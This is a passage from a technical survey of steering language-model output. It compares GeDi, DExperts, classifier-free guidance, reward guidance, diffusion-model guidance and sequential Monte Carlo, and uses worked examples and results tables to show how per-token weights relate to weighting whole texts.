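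The fading weight fits the sentiment result, since a filter that stays equally strict suits long passages. A weakness in the filter may explain the toxicity result. Used alone, the filter can't remove a toxic token whose probability exceeds ρ, because it must keep tokens with a total probability of at least 1 − ρ, and all the other tokens together hold less than that. Greedy decoding then picks the toxic token. This may have happened often, because Krause and colleagues chose prompts that made toxic continuations likely. Adding a weight lowers the toxic token's probability before the filter is applied, so the filter can then remove it.

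The LSTM result supports using a full language model as the guide, but it does not show how well FUDGE works. This LSTM averaged its hidden states over the whole text, as PPLM's classifier does, which dilutes the effect of each new token.

### Speed and the book-prompt study

Krause and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as it generated 256-token texts on one graphics card. It took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi's 345-million-parameter guide and 3.116 with PPLM, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM. The guide adds a fixed amount of time per token, so the relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows.

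For sentiment, the guide was trained on IMDb film reviews, and each system continued 50 passages from the openings of book chapters. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity, resemblance to a book and fluency. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for steering towards positive text and the second is for negative text.

| System | Positivity | Book-like | Fluency | Label fidelity |
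|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, greedy | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.35 | – |
| GeDi, greedy | 3.73 / 2.15 | 4.18 / 4.21 | 4.43 / 4.06 | 96% / 96% |
| PPLM, greedy | 3.70 / 2.57 | 4.31 / 4.31 | 4.37 / 4.21 | 76% / 78% |
| Guide writing by itself, greedy | 3.13 / 2.30 | 3.18 / 2.70 | 3.83 / 3.68 | 62% / 76% |
| CTRL, greedy | 2.85 / 2.87 | 3.76 / 3.59 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 48% / 48% |
| Unsteered, sampled | 2.89 | 4.45 | 4.16 | – |
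| GeDi, sampled | 3.82 / 2.04 | 4.17 / 4.01 | 4.35 / 3.88 | 100% / 98% |
| PPLM, sampled | 3.47 / 2.56 | 4.24 / 4.15 | 4.00 / 4.03 | 66% / 62% |

The best evidence that contrasting the codes works comes from comparing GeDi with its own guide. Annotators thought that 61 percent of the texts the guide generated by itself resembled film reviews, compared with fewer than 5 percent of GeDi's. For example, given a passage in which a woman named Tracy welcomes Jennifer and Bella to her office, the guide continued under the positive code by praising Jennifer Aniston's acting. When the same network was used as a classifier to steer GPT-2 XL, the continuation had a narrator who loves working with the girls.

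GeDi's advantage over PPLM is smaller than label fidelity, the automatic measure, suggests. With greedy decoding, GeDi scored 20 points higher on this measure for positive text, but human readers found the two equally positive (p = 0.99). GeDi was clearly stronger for negative text, and with sampling it was clearly stronger for both positive and negative text.

Negative steering also lowered fluency under greedy decoding, from 4.35 to 4.06. Readers found GeDi's texts less book-like than unsteered ones in every setting, though the difference for positively steered text under greedy decoding could have been due to chance.

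### Topics the guide never saw

With several topics, applying Bayes' rule directly takes one pass per topic, as in the reimplementation in *FAST*. Krause and colleagues needed only two passes because they turned each topic into a yes-or-no question. The control code is "true" or "false", and the topic's name follows as the first token of the text. In training, half of the texts have "true" followed by their correct topic, and the other half have "false" followed by a randomly chosen wrong topic. At generation time, a user can use any word as the topic, including one that was never a topic in training.

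To test this, they trained four guides on news articles covering four topics, leaving a different topic out of each guide's training data. The numbers below measure label fidelity.

| Topic | Unsteered | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic left out | Guide by itself, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 10% |
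| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 50% |

The results for sports and business are impressive because the guide relied only on its pretrained knowledge of those words. The 84 percent for science is less impressive, since the unsteered model already wrote about science 68 percent of the time. Steering hardly improved the result for world news, perhaps because the word "world" by itself doesn't suggest foreign affairs. Steering the topic also doesn't make the text accurate. When steered towards "history", GPT-2 XL generated text claiming that Richard II was descended from Henry VIII, who was born 91 years after Richard died.

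The 2020 version, which trained on all four topics and tested other words, steered less well towards new topics after long prompts. A long prompt makes the base model more likely to stay on its existing subject. If prompt tokens count towards t, a long prompt also weakens the steering. For example, at a weight of 150 and P = 0.5, the effective exponent is 7.5 after ten tokens and 0.5 after 150.

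## Weights on likelihood ratios and rewards instead of a classifier

GeDi turns the probabilities of two conditional language models into a classifier's probability and then applies the weight. DExperts skips the classifier and puts the weight on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned one language model, the expert p⁺, on text with the wanted attribute, and another, the anti-expert p⁻, on text with the opposite attribute. Both read the same prefix as the base model, and each candidate token gets the score

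p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · [p⁺(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) / p⁻(x_t | x_{1:t−1})]^α

before renormalising. In terms of logits, this is z + α(z⁺ − z⁻).

With GPT-2 Large as the base model, Liu, Sap and colleagues set α to 2.0 for avoiding toxicity after looking at the tradeoff between detoxification and fluency. They trained the toxicity models on online comments, using about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had marked toxic and 1.4 million that none had. They trained each sentiment model on about 4,000 film reviews and set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. A negative α inverts the ratio, so the same two models steer in both directions.

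### A ratio without a ceiling

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a prefix's probability under p⁺ to its probability under p⁻ is proportional to a classifier's odds that the text has the attribute, p(a | x_{1:t}) / p(ā | x_{1:t}). The earlier tokens contribute the same factor for every candidate next token, so that factor cancels in renormalising. DExperts therefore raises these odds to the power α, whereas the weighted distribution raises the classifier's probability to the power ω.

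Odds have no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. In GeDi's example, *amazing* was nine times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one, and *cinematic* was equally likely under both. With α = 2, DExperts would multiply the probability of *amazing* relative to *cinematic* by 81. A prefix classifier with ω = 2 could multiply that relative probability by at most 4, because *cinematic* scores 0.5 and the maximum score is 1.

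DExperts also doesn't account for how positive the text already is. Both experts condition on the prefix, but the formula uses only their probabilities for the next token. Once the text is clearly positive, an unnormalised classifier stops steering, but DExperts still multiplies by 81. That helps when a harmless text could turn toxic at any moment, but it seems wasteful for a review already certain to be positive, because it keeps distorting the wording.

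For small differences between candidates, the two kinds of weight can be converted. If P is the classifier's current probability of the attribute, a weight of ω on an unnormalised prefix classifier acts like an exponent of ω(1 − P) on the likelihood ratio, so α corresponds to

ω = α / (1 − P)

An α of 2.0 matches an ω of 4 when the text so far is neutral (P = 0.5), and an ω of 20 when P is 0.9. GeDi divides its evidence by the length of the text, so at the twentieth token the matching GeDi weight for neutral text is 80.

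Because the ratio has no ceiling, it can give a rare token far too high a score. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the experts' tiny probabilities for it happen to differ by a factor of 1,000. With α = 2, the token's score becomes 10^−6 × 10^6 = 1, which equals the total probability of the base model's whole vocabulary before steering. DExperts avoids this by applying the ratio only to the base model's nucleus, the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. Liu, Sap and colleagues then sample from these candidates without further truncation, so no token from the unreliable tail can return. As with FUDGE's shortlist, this also excludes any suitable word outside the nucleus.

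DExperts also tests a version without an expert, using the base model in its place. The score becomes p · (p/p⁻)^α, or (1 + α)z − αz⁻ in logits. This version needs no examples of harmless text, but its output was less fluent and varied, which the paper attributes to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert had learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, so dividing by its probabilities probably penalises whatever is typical of comments. An expert trained on harmless comments cancels that penalty, much as GeDi's two codes cancel *cinematic*.

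### One model with and without the condition

The ratio can also come from a single model. Let p_c(x_t) be the model's probability for the next token with the condition and p_u(x_t) its probability without it, both after the same prefix. Rearranging Bayes' rule for the next token gives

p(a | x_{1:t}) / p(a | x_{1:t−1}) = p_c(x_t) / p_u(x_t)

The left side is the prefix classifier's probability for a candidate, divided by a constant that is the same for all candidates. A model that can write both with and without a condition therefore already contains a prefix classifier for that condition. Putting the weight on the right side gives

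p_u(x_t) · [p_c(x_t) / p_u(x_t)]^ω

Classifier-free guidance, which came to text from image generation, puts a weight ω on a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the wanted class with all text, so ω is exactly the weight on a classifier's probability. This is not true of α in DExperts, where the ratio compares the wanted class with the opposite class. Classifier-free guidance requires no classifier training, but every token takes two passes through the full model.

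For a language model, the condition is usually the prompt, and the second pass omits all or part of it. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied this to GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. They found that it improved question answering, reasoning, code and translation about as much as doubling the number of parameters. In a human evaluation, people preferred the guided version of the assistant GPT4All 75 percent of the time. Related methods differ mainly in what they compare. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe context-aware decoding, which compares predictions with and without a supplied document, and ROSE, which compares predictions from a prompt with those from one written to have the opposite effect.

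Papers write the weight in two ways. Let z_c be the logits with the condition and z_u those without it:

- **Direct form:** z_u + ω(z_c − z_u). Here 0 ignores the condition, and 1 gives ordinary conditional text.
- **Offset form:** z_c + w(z_c − z_u). Here 0 gives ordinary conditional text, and −1 ignores the condition.

Expanding both forms shows that ω = 1 + w. In the film example, a reported weight of 1 gives *superb* a probability of 0.20 in the direct form and 0.31 in the offset form. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) uses the direct form, and Wang and colleagues' survey uses the offset form. DExperts resembles the offset form, but its weight needs no correction because DExperts adds the difference to the logits of a third, unconditional model.

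The classifier implicit in classifier-free guidance estimates how strongly a text indicates which prompt it came from, so a text can score high without obeying the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for a sentence without the word "rain", a sentence that mentions rain may still be clearly related to the request, and raising the weight can make such sentences more likely.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, give a formula for this. For a small offset weight w, one guided step changes the probability of eventual success by about

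w · Cov(z_c − z_u, q)

where q is the chance that each possible next state leads to a text that meets the constraint. The covariance, taken over the next states that the model might choose, is positive only if the tokens that guidance favours are also the ones that lead to success. Exact conditioning on success would instead gain the variance of q divided by its mean, the same expression that gave 16 percentage points in the film example. Guidance gets nothing from that variance if its direction has nothing to do with success, and it does harm if the covariance is negative.

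One experiment tested LLaDA, an open model that fills in masked text, on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, using a guidance weight of w = 2 (ω = 3). Every task contained some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that failed either way and some that guidance harmed. A task's average success rate doesn't show these differences.

### Rewards in place of probabilities

Another group of methods replaces the classifier with a reward model, which gives a text a score r without necessarily treating it as a probability. The steered distribution is proportional to

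p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

which is also the target of fine-tuning with a KL penalty of β. As shown earlier, this is the weighted distribution with ω = 1/β when r(x) = log p(a|x).

For any other reward, β has no fixed equivalent in ω. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are renormalised, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β tuned for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

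Rewards often lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward r is the probability p(a|x) itself and β is 0.1. In the film example, *superb* scores 0.95 and *fine* 0.6, so the reward multiplies the probability of *superb* relative to *fine* by exp(3.5), or about 33. A classifier with ω = 10, which equals 1/β, would multiply it by about 99. For *long* (0.4) against *dull* (0.1), the factors are about 20 and about a million, because the classifier's weight applies to the logarithm of the probability, which changes faster when the probability is low. For small changes around a reward of r, the equivalent classifier weight is r/β, so it rises with the reward.

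Steering one token at a time requires a reward model that can score unfinished text. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) fine-tunes GPT-2 small for this, using texts labeled from 0 to 1 by how much of the attribute they contain. The model is trained to predict the finished text's reward at every prefix, much as FUDGE gives every fragment the label of the whole text. Because the model processes text only from left to right, its stored results for earlier tokens stay valid when a token is added, so scoring a candidate requires processing only the new token.

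The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues estimates the expected reward of the base model's continuations. It can be trained on texts from other sources, with rewards computed in advance, but the base model has to be available during training.

Even when the reward is log p(a|x), its expected value over the continuations of a prefix can differ from the log-probability that the classifier form needs. Suppose half the continuations of a prefix end in a text that scores 0.9 and half in one that scores 0.1. A prefix classifier gives the average, 0.5, whereas averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.3. Compared with a second prefix that always leads to a score of 0.4, the first therefore ranks higher under the classifier but lower under the expected log-reward. The two forms agree on finished texts, but they agree on prefixes only if the scorer estimates log p(a | x_{1:t}) directly.

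### Models that fill in many tokens at once

All the methods so far assume that a model writes from left to right, but diffusion language models don't. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats until no blanks are left. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports that two commercial systems, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, generated about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly ten times as fast as comparable left-to-right models.

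Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, adapted classifier guidance to such models. Let u be the current, partly filled text and v the text after the next step. The target for one step is

p(v | u) · p(a | v)^γ

up to renormalising, so γ has the same role as ω. The classifier needs training on partly filled texts, just as FUDGE's needs training on prefixes.

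Normalising this product is the difficulty. With 128 positions and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, there are about 10^574 possible texts v. Schiff and colleagues therefore assume that, given u, the steered choices at different positions are independent. Each position i then has its own small distribution:

p(v_i | u) · p(a | u with v_i at position i)^γ

The sum for each position now has only 30,522 terms.

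The assumption fails when words matter in combination. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks in "The film was ___ ___", choosing *very* or *not* for the first and *good* or *bad* for the second, all equally likely. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and the other two combinations are negative. Taken separately, each of the four words leads to a positive review half the time. The classifier therefore gives them all 0.5, so changing γ has no effect and half the reviews come out negative. Filling one blank per step solves this, because the classifier can score the second word once the first is filled in. But these models are fast because they fill many blanks at once, so steering them more accurately this way makes them slower.

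Even with independence, scoring every token at every position takes 128 × 30,522 classifier evaluations, or about 3.9 million per step. Schiff and colleagues instead use the classifier's gradient to estimate how much each substitution would change log p(a|u). One forward and one backward pass then give approximate scores for all 3.9 million candidates. PPLM also uses a gradient, but it moves the cache by a step of fixed length. Schiff and colleagues use the gradient to score each token, so γ is still an exponent on the classifier's probability, though that probability is approximate.

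A classifier can give accurate probabilities and still have an inaccurate gradient. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) construct classifiers whose probabilities approach the correct ones while the error in their gradients grows without limit. They do this by adding tiny, rapid ripples to the correct probabilities. They also prove that if a classifier is smooth enough, a small error in its probabilities guarantees a small error in its gradient. Their theorems cover continuous diffusion, the kind used for images, but the shortcut for text also depends on gradients, and a large γ multiplies the gradient errors.

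Schiff and colleagues tested guidance on strings that describe molecules, with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. They steered towards molecules with many rings and drew 1,024 samples from each system. FUDGE, whose weight they tuned for this comparison instead of leaving it at 1, produced about 281 valid molecules, 104 of them new, with 4.9 rings on average among the new ones. Their best guided diffusion model, which can replace a token after writing it, produced 897 valid molecules, 432 of them new, with an average of 4.8 rings. The same guidance produced only 113 valid molecules with a masked diffusion model, which never revises a token, so part of the improvement over FUDGE comes from being able to correct mistakes.

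### Measured weights

Schiff and colleagues also tested several weights when using classifier-free guidance in the direct form to generate DNA for a chosen species. In the table, the first figure in each pair shows how well a separate classifier recognised the intended species (the F1 score, at best 1). The second shows how well another classifier could tell the output from real DNA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

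| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.97 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.93 |
| Diffusion that can revise tokens | 0.91 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.87 |

In every row, a higher weight made the DNA easier to recognise as artificial. Control kept improving with the weight only for the model that can revise its tokens. For the left-to-right model, any weight above plain conditioning made both measures worse.

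Small weights also worked best in a more recent study of text generation. In *Next-Concept Modeling*, Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) built a model that first generates a coarse summary of a text in numerical codes and then adds finer levels, predicting all the codes in a level at once. When they varied the weight w of classifier-free guidance, ROUGE scores for one-sentence news summaries peaked at w = 0.5, and BLEU for German–English translation peaked at w = 1.0. These values only make sense in the offset form, because in the direct form a weight of 1.0 gives the unguided model, yet guidance at w = 1.0 raised BLEU from 22.6 to 23.9. The best values of ω were therefore probably about 1.5 for summaries and 2 for translation.

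Guidance improved summaries only slightly. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, rose from 28.0 to 28.2, while the number of model calls doubled from 8 to 16. Kumbong and colleagues raised the score to 29.6 by generating 16 unguided summaries and keeping the one most similar to the rest, which took 128 calls. Guidance helps other models much more. It raised the BLEU score of ELF, a model that refines continuous representations of tokens, from 17.2 to 26.4 on the same translation task.

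Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, searched for the best constant weight for LLaDA on several rewriting tasks. Their γ is an offset weight, and its best values of 1 to 1.5 correspond to an ω of 2 to 2.5. The same weight was best for changing a sentence's sentiment in either direction, but the change succeeded 99.0 percent of the time from positive to negative and only 32.8 percent from negative to positive. The weight is therefore a poor indicator of how much control it gives, even within one model and one kind of task.

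By late 2026, researchers were applying the same arithmetic to conditions other than attributes. In *Cola2* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one model plans the meaning of a passage and a second writes the words. Guidance adjusts how closely the second follows the plan. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes guidance as one of a family of operations that includes satisfying both of two conditions, satisfying either one, and avoiding a condition.

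### Converting the settings

The table converts each method's setting to an equivalent weight ω on an unnormalised classifier's probability. P is that classifier's current probability of the attribute, and t is the length of the text so far. An equivalent weight that depends on P, t or r holds for small differences between candidates and changes as the text grows.

| Method | Setting | What multiplies the base model's probability | Equivalent in ω |
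|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | none | p(a \| x_{1:t}) | 1 |
| FUDGE, topic lists of N words | λ | (q_1 · … · q_N)^(λ/N) | λ/N |
| PPLM | step size α | no explicit factor; it changes the cache | no general formula |
| PPLM, final mixture | γ | (p̃/p)^γ | γ, on the classifier implied by p̃/p |
| GeDi | ω | length-normalised classifier probability, to the power ω | about ω/t |
| DExperts | α | (p⁺/p⁻)^α | α/(1 − P) |
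| DExperts without an expert | α | (p/p⁻)^α | −α, on the unwanted attribute's probability |
| Classifier-free guidance, direct form | ω | (conditional / unconditional)^ω | ω |
| Classifier-free guidance, offset form | w | (conditional / unconditional)^(1+w) | 1 + w |
| Reward guidance, r = log p(a\|x) | β | exp(r/β) | 1/β |
| Reward guidance, r = p(a\|x) | β | exp(r/β) | r/β |
| Classifier guidance in diffusion models | γ | p(a \| current text with the new token)^γ, at each position | γ |

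## Why weighting each token differs from weighting whole texts

The conversions above compare candidates for a single next token and do not apply to whole texts. A sampler that raises the prefix classifier's probability to the power ω at every token produces the weighted distribution over whole texts when ω is 1, but generally not at other weights.

### The average of a power and the power of an average

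Token weighting draws each token from

q_ω(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) = p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · p(a | x_{1:t})^ω / N_ω(x_{1:t−1})

Here N_ω is the average of p(a | x_{1:t})^ω over next tokens drawn from the base model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. At ω = 1 this average is p(a | x_{1:t−1}), so the formula becomes the exact token rule given earlier and whole texts follow p(x|a).

To find the right rule for other weights, start from the weighted distribution and add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with a given prefix:

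p_ω(x_{1:t}) = p(x_{1:t}) · M_ω(x_{1:t}) / Z_ω

M_ω(x_{1:t}) = Σ p(x_{t+1:n} | x_{1:t}) · p(a | x_{1:n})^ω

The sum runs over all continuations. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives

p_ω(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) = p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · M_ω(x_{1:t}) / M_ω(x_{1:t−1})

So the correct factor for a prefix is M_ω, the average of p(a|x)^ω over continuations. Token weighting instead uses p(a | x_{1:t})^ω, which is the average of p(a|x) raised to the power ω. The two rules agree only if the ratio between these factors is the same for every candidate. At ω = 2, M_ω exceeds the token rule's factor by the variance of p(a|x) across continuations. For any weight above 1, M_ω is at least as large as the token rule's factor, and the two are equal only when every continuation has the same p(a|x). Token weighting therefore undervalues prefixes whose continuations differ in p(a|x) when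 the weight is above 1, and overvalues them when it is below 1.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove the general result for any score on finished texts. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls the missing part a "future correction" and shows that without it, a rule is exact only at the last token.

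When ω is a whole number, M_ω is the probability that all ω judges on the panel approve the same continuation. The token rule's factor is the probability that ω judges, each reading a separate continuation, all approve. The second probability is lower when some continuations of the opening are more likely to be approved than others.

Sampling temperature has the same problem. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature at each token is the same as raising the probability of whole texts to a power. In their example, one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.40, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.25 each, or 0.50 in total. Squaring whole-text probabilities favours the first opening, by 0.16 to 0.125, while squaring token probabilities favours the second, by 0.25 to 0.16.

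### Two openings that show the gap

Suppose the base model begins half its texts with opening A and half with opening B. A always leads to a text that the classifier scores at 0.5. B leads to a text scored 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A correct prefix classifier gives both openings 0.5, so token weighting leaves the split between them unchanged, whatever the weight.

At ω = 2, the average of the squared scores is 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so the weighted distribution gives B a probability of 2/3. The gap between A and B widens as ω increases. Both methods avoid the text scored 0, so a new judge would always approve a text that begins with B, and would approve one that begins with A half the time.

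| ω | B's share, whole texts | B's share, token weighting | Approval, whole texts | Approval, token weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |

Raising the weight does not help the token rule here, because the choice that matters comes at the first token, where the prefix classifier gives the openings the same score.

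Suppose the attribute is a plain fact, such as whether a couplet rhymes. Finished texts then score 0 or 1, so weighting whole texts gives the same distribution for every positive ω. Suppose the base model is again equally likely to write either opening, and completes the rhyme with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second. Under whole-text weighting, the first opening's share is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75, for every positive ω. Under token weighting, its share is 0.75 at ω = 1, 0.90 at ω = 2 and 0.96 at ω = 3.

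With a correct classifier, this shift only reduces variety, since every steered couplet already rhymes at ω = 1. Out of 100 couplets, 25 should use the harder opening, but at ω = 3 only about four do. The loss compounds over a text. If a text involves three independent choices like this one, 1 in 64 texts should take the harder option every time, but token weighting at ω = 3 reduces that to about 1 in 22,000.

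Real language models show a related effect when their probabilities are multiplied. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying next-token probabilities favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either opening. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured names such as Carl Sagan. Across 200 completions, the whole-text scores correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", while the token-level scores correlated at 0.090. The token-level rule fails here even without an exponent above 1, because the next-token probabilities after one opening don't reflect how probable the continuations are, on average,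 after the other. DExperts also multiplies next-token probabilities from separate models, so it can miss its whole-text target even with α = 1.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling samples exactly from the weighted distribution if it keeps each finished text x with probability p(a|x)^ω and discards it otherwise. The classifier only has to score finished texts, so this method avoids errors from scoring prefixes.

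Rejection sampling takes 1/Z_ω attempts per kept text, which is fine for a mild weight and a common attribute. But at a weight of 30, the sampler would keep one in 24 texts that score 0.9 and one in 4.5 million that score 0.6. Zhao and colleagues had a small story-writing model produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to do this.

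Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* why sampling token by token can take much less computation than rejection sampling on whole texts. The computation for rejection sampling grows with the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any whole text. With correct prefix scores, the computation for token-level sampling depends on the largest factor for a single token, multiplied by the number of tokens. A target that at most doubles each token's probability can make a 40-token text a trillion times more probable.

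### Reweighting many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo lies between these two. It keeps a set of unfinished drafts, usually called particles, and moves its effort to the promising ones as they grow. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. In its simplest form, the algorithm repeats three steps:

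1. The base model adds one token to every draft.
2. The algorithm multiplies each draft's weight by its new prefix score divided by its old one. For a finished text, the new score is p(a|x)^ω itself.
3. It draws a new set of drafts from the old set in proportion to their weights, so strong drafts appear several times and weak ones disappear. All weights then become equal again.

The intermediate scores cancel over a whole text, leaving p(a|x)^ω. A bad prefix score therefore wastes drafts but does not change the weighted distribution, which the output approaches as the number of drafts grows.

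In the first example with ω = 2, both openings have a token-rule score of 0.25. Of 100 drafts, on average 50 begin with A and 50 with B, and the first reweighting changes nothing because their scores are equal. When the texts are finished, each A draft has a weight of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. Of the B drafts, 25 have a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4 and 25 have a weight of 0. The total weight is 50 for A and 100 for B, so B gets its correct share of 2/3.

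The drafts can also come from token weighting instead of the base model. Each draft's weight must then include the factor N_ω(x_{1:t−1}) / p(a | x_{1:t−1})^ω for every step, which corrects the bias from token weighting. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this correction in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their token-level rule blocked any token that would break a grammar. The full method used ten drafts, the correction, resampling and a slower check, such as running the unfinished program on a test case. The figures are accuracies, except for molecules, where they are a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1.

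| Task | Base model | Token-level rule | Rule with correction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Data-science code | 0.21 | – | – | 0.41 |

The correction alone added about four points on two tasks and nothing on planning goals. Most of the improvement came from the slower checks and resampling. Loula and colleagues call the gains from the correction modest, and suggest that the token rule's bias may be milder in code-like formats than in ordinary prose. On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as a version without resampling that used ten times as many drafts. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

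In an October 2026 experiment, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues compared the method with FUDGE (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). They wanted small models to use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing", when chatting with learners of English. They scored drafts with short programs instead of trained classifiers. A model with half a billion parameters used the target construction 58 percent of the time with one draft and 98 percent with eight.

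On a harder task, with up to six constructions in one reply, an earlier team had steered Llama 3.1 8B with FUDGE and reached 69.1 percent on average. Sequential Monte Carlo on the same model reached 67.5 percent with four drafts, 71.6 with eight and 78.1 with 32. The two systems used different scoring signals as well as different samplers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of token weighting. More drafts took more time. With 32 drafts, the 8B model generated 60 words a minute in the first experiment, slower than learners' estimated reading speed of 70 to 90.

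Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound how far the output can be from the target:

error ≤ √(H² · C · (D + 1) / N)

H is the number of tokens, C the largest factor by which the target raises any one token's probability, D a measure of the error in the prefix scores, and N the number of drafts. For 100 tokens with C = 2 and perfect scores, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take two million drafts in the worst case. The experiments above used 50 or fewer. But even with perfect scores, the number of drafts the standard algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the length, whereas plain token-by-token sampling would need one. Golowich and colleagues remove this inefficiency by accepting or rejecting each extended draft instead of reweighting it.

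### Training a prefix score for the weighted target

A developer who could compute M_ω could sample the weighted distribution exactly by multiplying each token's probability by M_ω, without generating many drafts. Because M_ω is an average over continuations, a model can learn it from texts that the base model generates. The training would be similar to how FUDGE learns p(a | x_{1:t}), but with p(a|x)^ω as the label for every prefix of a text x. In the first example at ω = 2, the model would learn 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B.

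The exponent is now inside the training labels, so each new weight requires retraining. Large weights are also hard to learn. At ω = 30, a text scored 0.6 gets a label of about 0.0000002, and the averages depend almost entirely on rare texts with high scores.

Zhao and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which raises the scores of prefixes from texts that follow the target distribution and lowers the scores of prefixes that the current scores make too likely. They measured the KL divergence between the target and the output of token-by-token sampling with the learned scores. When GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review, the divergence was 0.55 nats with contrastive training, 1.01 with FUDGE's training and 1.04 for a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. For toxic stories, the divergences were 1.11, 3.24 and 0.98 nats, respectively.

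All of these tests used ω = 1. At that weight, FUDGE's rule would be exact if its classifier were correct, so the tests compare ways of learning a prefix score, not ways of applying a weight. For ω = 10, Zhao and colleagues show an example story but report no divergences, because they had no exact samples to compare with.

Small errors in a learned score can add up over a long text. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the target excludes c. The prefix score is correct except that it is slightly too high whenever the last letter is an a. If it is 10 percent too high, 52.4 percent of the letters are a's instead of half. The difference is barely noticeable in a short text, but over thousands of letters the output hardly overlaps with the target.

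Rohatgi and colleagues correct this by letting the sampler sometimes delete its last token, with a probability that depends on the scores. In the long run, the finished texts follow the target even if the scores for unfinished texts are wrong. The number of steps grows with the square of the text's length, and the steps must run one after another, while sequential Monte Carlo can extend its drafts in parallel.

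### Whether users need the exact target

Someone who wants a pleasant review or a polite reply may not care which distribution it came from. For that user, it can be an advantage that token weighting favors openings that usually turn out well without further steering, because a real prefix classifier makes mistakes later in the text. If steering in the rhyme example stopped after the opening, 75 percent of couplets would rhyme at ω = 1 and 88 percent at ω = 3. Token weighting also needs only one draft and can show each word as soon as it is chosen.

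Some recent results support this view. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the next-token probabilities a model gives after each of several separate attempts to reason through a problem. Adding a whole-text correction with multiple drafts mostly changed how the answers were worded, not whether they solved the task, so the token rule, which needs less compute, remained the main method. Golowich and colleagues found that their theory predicted sampling error well but not accuracy on mathematics problems, where scores further from the target often gave more correct answers.

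Other evidence favours aiming for the exact whole-text product. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, closer approximations to it were mostly more accurate, and Loula and colleagues never found that the correction did harm. The first example above also shows that token weighting can reduce quality as well as variety. It keeps approval at 75 percent, while the same weight on whole texts would raise it to 83 or 90 percent.

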